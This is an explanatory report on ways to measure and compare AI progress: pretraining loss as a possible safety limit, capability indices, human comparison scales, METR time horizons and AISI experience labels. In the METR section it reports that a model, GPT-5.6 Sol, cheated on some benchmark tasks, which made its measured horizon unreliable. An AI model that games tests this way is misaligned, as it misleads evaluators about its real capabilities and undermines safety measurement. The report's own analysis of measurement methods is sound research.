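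In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using loss to compare AI developers and inform shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's own record. Some of the figures appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

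Loss avoids some of the ECI's problems. OpenAI measured all 13 models on the same text, taken from its own code, so nobody had to link easy tests to hard ones. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the results for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

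The ratio is large partly because its denominator is small. If loss had been falling by 0.04 a year before 2026, the new pace would be four times as fast. METR's estimates range from about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Days of learning is an unstable metric for tenth-graders for the same reason, because their annual gain is small.

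The slow rate also describes the years it covers poorly, because it averages a rapid fall in loss with a long plateau. At 0.022 a year, the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have taken more than three and a half years, but OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

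This pattern suggests OpenAI may have been catching up in 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. gw does not claim to be certain, but thinks METR should have included this as the leading explanation.

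The baseline makes gw's account persuasive but does not rule out a lasting acceleration. If OpenAI was catching up, as in gw's account, the fall in loss should slow once it has used the accumulated improvements and spare computing power, whereas the steep fall should continue through 2027 if AI research itself has become faster.

Part of the change could also be an artefact. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens for GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. The newer system has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer and harder to predict. Without a correction, the switch would understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the baseline too slow, but it would not explain a steep fall two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects a measurement problem, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts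 that the whole pattern is an artefact.

Anthropic's figures give some support to the idea of a general acceleration. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before that while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different text, so their losses are not directly comparable.

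If AI in general had become seven times faster, the ECI should have bent upwards in early 2026 as well. METR found no such bend in the ECI or in its own capability index, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). As a possible explanation, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, and that companies can raise benchmark scores by improving that skill while loss hardly changes.

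Pretraining loss and capability scores can give very different estimates of the gap between two models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. At the frontier rate of 14.2 points a year, the 22-point gap equals about 19 months of progress.

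In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), objects to using loss as a limit mainly because large-scale reinforcement learning has greatly raised capability, as the ECI measures it, with almost no change in loss. He still values loss as a research tool, for example to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's argument, notes that a limit on pretraining would also give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

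These are good reasons not to treat a fall in loss as a measure of overall progress, and the sevenfold figure does not justify dividing ECI gaps by a rate seven times as high. These reasons are weaker objections to using loss as one of several limits, which is closer to what Pachocki proposed. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would adopt limits based on loss "and other measurements" and would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

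A limit of this kind is a fixed level, so companies would need a reference rate only to predict how soon they will reach it. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the pace METR measured after February 2026, and nearly three years at the earlier pace.

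## Converting AI scores into human time

Fourteen ECI points is about a year of progress for the best AI models. To say how much human learning it equals, one would have to divide it by the rate at which people gain points on the same scale:

months of human learning = model's score gain ÷ people's gain per month at that score

AI scores can be converted into human time only if people and AI models are scored on the same scale. The questions that are hard for people must also be hard for models, because otherwise the same score reflects different skills. Someone must also have measured how fast people at the model's score improve. In the Nigerian tutoring trial, all the learners were people, so only the rate of improvement was in serious doubt.

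### Putting people on the models' scale

By March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, had tried to place humans on a scale much like the ECI. It started from the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same equation as the ECI but different units. On this scale, zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

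The lab collected people's scores on the same benchmarks from earlier studies. It grouped the people by expertise, then added each group to the data as if it were another AI model.

| Group | Position on the scale | Nearest models | Human scores used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | Models of late 2022 | 3 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus | 4 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 |
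| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | Above GPT-5 (2.81 in this fit) | 2 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | Above every model | 2 |

On this scale, the best models overtook skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. The lab expected them to reach top performers in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. gentic.news' *AI Now Surpasses Human Experts in Technical Domains, Study Finds* (2026) reported this as a general result about technical fields. The lab's claim is narrower. The lab warns that benchmarks leave out the ambiguity, social context and lengthy revision in real jobs, so a model at expert level on the scale may not be able to replace an expert.

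Fourteen human scores are very few to build a scale on, and some of them are odd. Only the skilled generalists have scores on enough benchmarks to meet Epoch AI's minimum of four. The position of top performers depends on two people, a leading player of a geography game and a mathematics olympiad medallist, who each scored 90%. One of the two scores for expert committees is the rate at which experts agreed with each other, not a test result. The 89.8% for domain experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, is an estimate by the exam's creators.

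In the next version, the lab relabelled the medallist as a domain expert and attributed the 89.8% to the best high-school students instead of domain experts. Both choices are defensible, but a group whose members can change this much does not represent a fixed level of education.

### Puzzles that people find easy

With all 38 benchmarks included, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. The lab had to drop eight benchmarks to get the groups into a sensible order.

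The scale measures a benchmark's difficulty by how badly AI models do on it. Three volunteers scored 100% on VPCT, a set of picture puzzles that models have done poorly on, so their estimated capability is very high. Crowd workers got a low estimate because they scored 34.5% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The lab counted both groups as average humans. The experts had mostly taken hard science tests and had no chance to earn credit for easy puzzles.

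An invented example shows why no single position can fit. Suppose models find a set of picture puzzles hard (difficulty 3) and a science exam easier (difficulty 1), and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. A group of people scores 88% on the puzzles and 27% on the exam. The group's puzzle score corresponds to 5 on the scale and its exam score to 0. At the midpoint, 2.5, the equation predicts 38% on the puzzles and 82% on the exam, so it wrongly predicts that the group does better on the exam than on the puzzles.

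Missing data made the problem worse. When the lab filled some gaps with guessed scores, most of the expert groups moved back above average humans, though average humans still ranked too high. The lab expects more data to help, but it won't change the fact that the puzzles and the exam have a different order of difficulty for people than for models.

Dropping the awkward benchmarks leaves a scale for technical and scientific tests only. That is reasonable to measure, but it can't support the claim that a model has reached the level of a person after so many years of learning. People learn to solve simple picture puzzles long before university chemistry, so a model that can do the chemistry but not the puzzles doesn't match any stage of human learning.

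### Four skills instead of one

The lab concluded that people and models need to be measured on more than one axis, and by the end of August 2026 it had fitted a version with four. Each person or model has four abilities, and each benchmark gives them different weights, so a test-taker can be strong in science and weak at puzzles. The lab named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

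| Skill | Typical benchmarks | The best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average humans, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because only older models have taken these tests |

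This version predicts held-out scores far better than a single axis does. It also removes the absurd ranking, but partly by assumption. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and without further constraints, repeated runs produced different sets of skills. The lab therefore required experts to be at least as good as average people at everything. That is sensible, but it means the lab assumed the order of the human groups rather than inferring it from the data.

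Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups in different positions, mostly lower on agentic skills. This shifted the forecast dates for overtaking each group by months or even years.

Measuring four skills would also give one model up to four learning times, and the scientific one would be odd because every model since 2023 scores above every human group on that axis. The lab doubts that this reflects an ability to do science, and thinks these benchmarks mostly reward recall across a whole field. On one set of chemistry questions, people with PhDs in the subject scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

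### Where human growth runs out

Even if the scale problem were solved, the conversion would still need a human growth rate, and school growth norms fall almost to zero by the end of high school.

Take an invented AI model that scores 6 points higher than its predecessor on two mathematics tests, one for fourth-graders and one for twelfth-graders. On both tests the SD of the students' scores is 20 points, so the improvement is 0.30 SD. Students gain 0.52 SD in the year to the end of fourth grade and 0.01 SD in the year to the end of twelfth:

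fourth grade: 0.30 ÷ 0.52 = 0.58 school years, or 104 days

twelfth grade: 0.30 ÷ 0.01 = 30 school years

The second result is not credible, because a broad test covers little of what twelfth-graders are studying. If students in a calculus class gained 1.5 SD a year on a calculus test, 0.30 SD on that test would equal 36 days.

School tests are also too easy for the best models. GPT-5.5 already has a perfect score on one of CAISI's mathematics tests. The tests that still separate frontier models are hard for trained adults, and no growth norms exist for expert adults.

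We can't get a growth rate from the lab's groups either. Skilled generalists and domain experts are exactly 1.00 apart on the one-axis scale, but we can't divide that distance by the years it takes to become an expert, because it comes from what the groups studied rather than how long they studied. On GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test, both groups consist of people who have a PhD or are working towards one, and they had spent about as long in education. The experts scored 70% to 81% on questions in their own subject, while the generalists scored 22% on questions outside theirs.

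Comparing AI scores with experts' scores doesn't show how quickly people improve. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in December 2025, experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on a set of open-ended biology questions. The best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. That doesn't make the models equivalent to biologists with 60% more training. To convert the difference into time, one would need to know how long biologists take to get from 38% to 61%, and perhaps most never do, because the questions cover more topics than a biologist learns in one career.

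Researchers could measure part of this by giving the same questions to doctoral students in each year of their training. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab would have liked such data, but notes that existing studies don't label people consistently enough to tell a second-year PhD student from a senior researcher. A growth rate for doctoral students would at least have a clear meaning, though it would stop applying at roughly the point where models overtake them.

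### METR's time horizon

METR avoids the missing growth rate by measuring the length of tasks in human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it estimated each model's horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length in minutes)

Here *a* reflects how capable the model is, and *b* is how much its log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, which is 2 to the power of *a*/*b* minutes. If *a* is 7 and *b* is 1, the horizon is 128 minutes, and the model should succeed on 88% of 32-minute tasks and 12% of 8.5-hour tasks.

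A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average over very uneven results. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times are less precise than figures in hours and minutes imply. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks. About four people typically attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and used a value supplied by an expert. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main creators, explains in a note for METR (2026) that using the ordinary mean would increase the average task time by about 25%. METR also excludes failed attempts, because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Including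 those attempts would increase the task times further.

These choices hardly affect the long-run trend, because the tasks range from seconds to many hours. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days since 2023. Kwa considers the trend's slope much more trustworthy than any single model's horizon.

Estimates of individual models' horizons became very uncertain in 2026 as models became too capable for the tasks to measure well. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than 20. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its successor, Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The same page reports that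 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

In November Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The update also included tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful.

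### Why working time is not learning time

METR measures only the time people spend working on a task, excluding any training they needed beforehand. A locksmith might open a door in three minutes after three years of training, while almost anyone can spend a day addressing envelopes. If a model's horizon rises from two hours to four, the people who set those times could already do both the two-hour and the four-hour tasks when METR tested them, without learning anything in between.

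The measure works because longer tasks tend to be harder for AI models, but difficulty doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Since a doubling of the horizon doesn't represent a fixed amount of capability, it couldn't represent a fixed amount of learning either.

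They also estimated each model's ability without using hours as the unit. After rescaling, those estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. This supports METR's ranking and its trend, but it also suggests that the published hours are close to being an ability score expressed in units of time.

The label also depends on the kind of work. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but those for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. For some work, human time may be the wrong measure. Nguyen and Fithian cite research in which it predicted AI success poorly on video tasks and on a broad range of paid work.

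A time horizon supports the claim that the model has an even chance of replacing about that much of a newcomer's uninterrupted work on a well-defined software task. METR compares its timed workers to new hires or freelancers because they don't know the project beforehand. Someone familiar with the code would be faster.

One could turn horizons into learning time by measuring people's horizons too. Suppose programmers with one year of experience succeeded on half of all one-hour tasks, and programmers with five years succeeded on half of all eight-hour tasks. The horizon would have doubled three times over four years of experience, so a doubling would equal 16 months of experience. METR's task lengths can't provide this rate, because they combine the successful attempts of people with different amounts of experience. A study that did provide it would need many more people, and timing just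 two people on each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a cheaper way to estimate task lengths. It estimates tasks' difficulty from AI models' results, calibrates these estimates against known human times, and then predicts how long people would need for new tasks. This could help with benchmarks that are too expensive to time. But using it to convert AI progress into human time is partly circular, because the models' own results would determine the length of the tasks used to judge them.

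### From capability scores to hours

Ho and colleagues linked their capability scale to METR's horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that appear in both datasets and checked it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The median for single benchmarks was 62%, among the 18 that had enough data. GPT-5 scored 2.65, which the formula converts to a horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's figure of two hours and 17 minutes.

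The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year on this scale. Each year would therefore multiply the horizon by 7.6, which is a doubling every four months. (The main text of the paper says about five.)

The formula can also be applied roughly to the ECI, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models are 0.84 apart on the older scale, so an ECI point is about 0.042 units and the horizon doubles every 4.5 points. The frontier gains 14.2 points a year, so its horizon doubles every 3.8 months. GPT-6 Astra, at 166, would have a horizon of about 36 hours. Both the doubling time and the Astra estimate are close to what METR reported in November, even though the line was fitted only to models from 2025 and earlier.

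Because the formula is exponential, a small error in the capability score greatly changes the horizon. Adding 0.1 to the score lengthens the horizon by 45%. Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028 and got a score of about 4.4 and a horizon of 17 weeks. By the formula, a score of 4.4 gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 weeks around the clock. The published 17 weeks makes sense only if the score was closer to 4.5 and a week means all 168 hours. Seventeen 40-hour weeks would be about a quarter of that time.

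The agreement with METR also holds only for tasks like METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the ECI-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At the OpenAI ratio, an ECI-based horizon of ten hours would correspond to 18 minutes on the company's own work. Because the comparison mixes different tasks and ways of judging success, the ratios don't measure METR's error, but they are a strong reason not to read a horizon derived from the ECI as a forecast of what a model can do in an office.

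### Years-of-experience labels

AISI's labels look more like learning time, because they refer to how long people have spent learning a skill. AISI sorts its hacking and cyber-defence tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. An apprentice has less than a year of experience and an expert typically has more than ten. The best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and about half two years later. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task.

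AISI assigns each task a level according to the skill and experience a person would need to complete it, so it doesn't follow from these levels that AI gained ten years of experience in two years. A person with ten years of experience could presumably do nearly all the apprentice-level tasks. The best models completed an occasional expert-level task but still failed half of the apprentice-level ones, a pattern that no amount of experience produces in a human professional.

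The number of years also describes who usually does such work. Some people could learn an expert-level task in three years, and others wouldn't manage it in 20. Experts spend much of their ten years on things other than the skill in question, so even a correct label is closer to an upper limit on learning time than an estimate of it. The labels suit AISI's main purpose, which is to track whether AI could give an inexperienced attacker abilities that used to require a specialist.

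AISI also rates the same kind of task by working time, using METR's method. The longest cyber tasks that models could complete in half of attempts grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months or faster. These lengths are experts' estimates, not measured times. An hour-long task might need one year of experience or ten, so working time and required experience can't be converted into each other.

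AISI could test its labels by giving the tasks to people with one, three and ten years of experience and publishing their success rates next to the models'. If people's success on practitioner-level tasks rose from 30% to 60% between the first year and the third, a model's improvement from 30% to 60% would correspond to two years of human experience on that kind of task. The figure for the same model might be different on apprentice-level tasks, and on expert-level tasks the human curve might end with the people who have ten years of experience.
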